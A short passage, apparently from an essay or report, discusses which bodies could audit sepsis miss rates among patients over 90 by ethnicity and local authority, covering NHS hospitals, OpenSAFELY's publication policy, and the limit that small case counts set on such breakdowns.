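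An NHS hospital in England has the easiest task, because it probably holds all three fields and the audit would help it meet a legal duty. Its clinical audit team can do the work with existing records. An independent researcher using OpenSAFELY could study patients over 90 by ethnicity but could not name the local authorities, because the platform's own policy forbids it. Another secure environment could allow the comparison if the counts were large enough.

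Those counts may be the hardest part everywhere. If a fifth of the 550 sepsis cases among patients over 69 in the Boston study were in people aged 90 or over, that age group would have only 110 cases to divide among all counties and ethnic groups. Even with full access to the data, one hospital could probably report little more than the miss rates for its largest district and its largest ethnic group.
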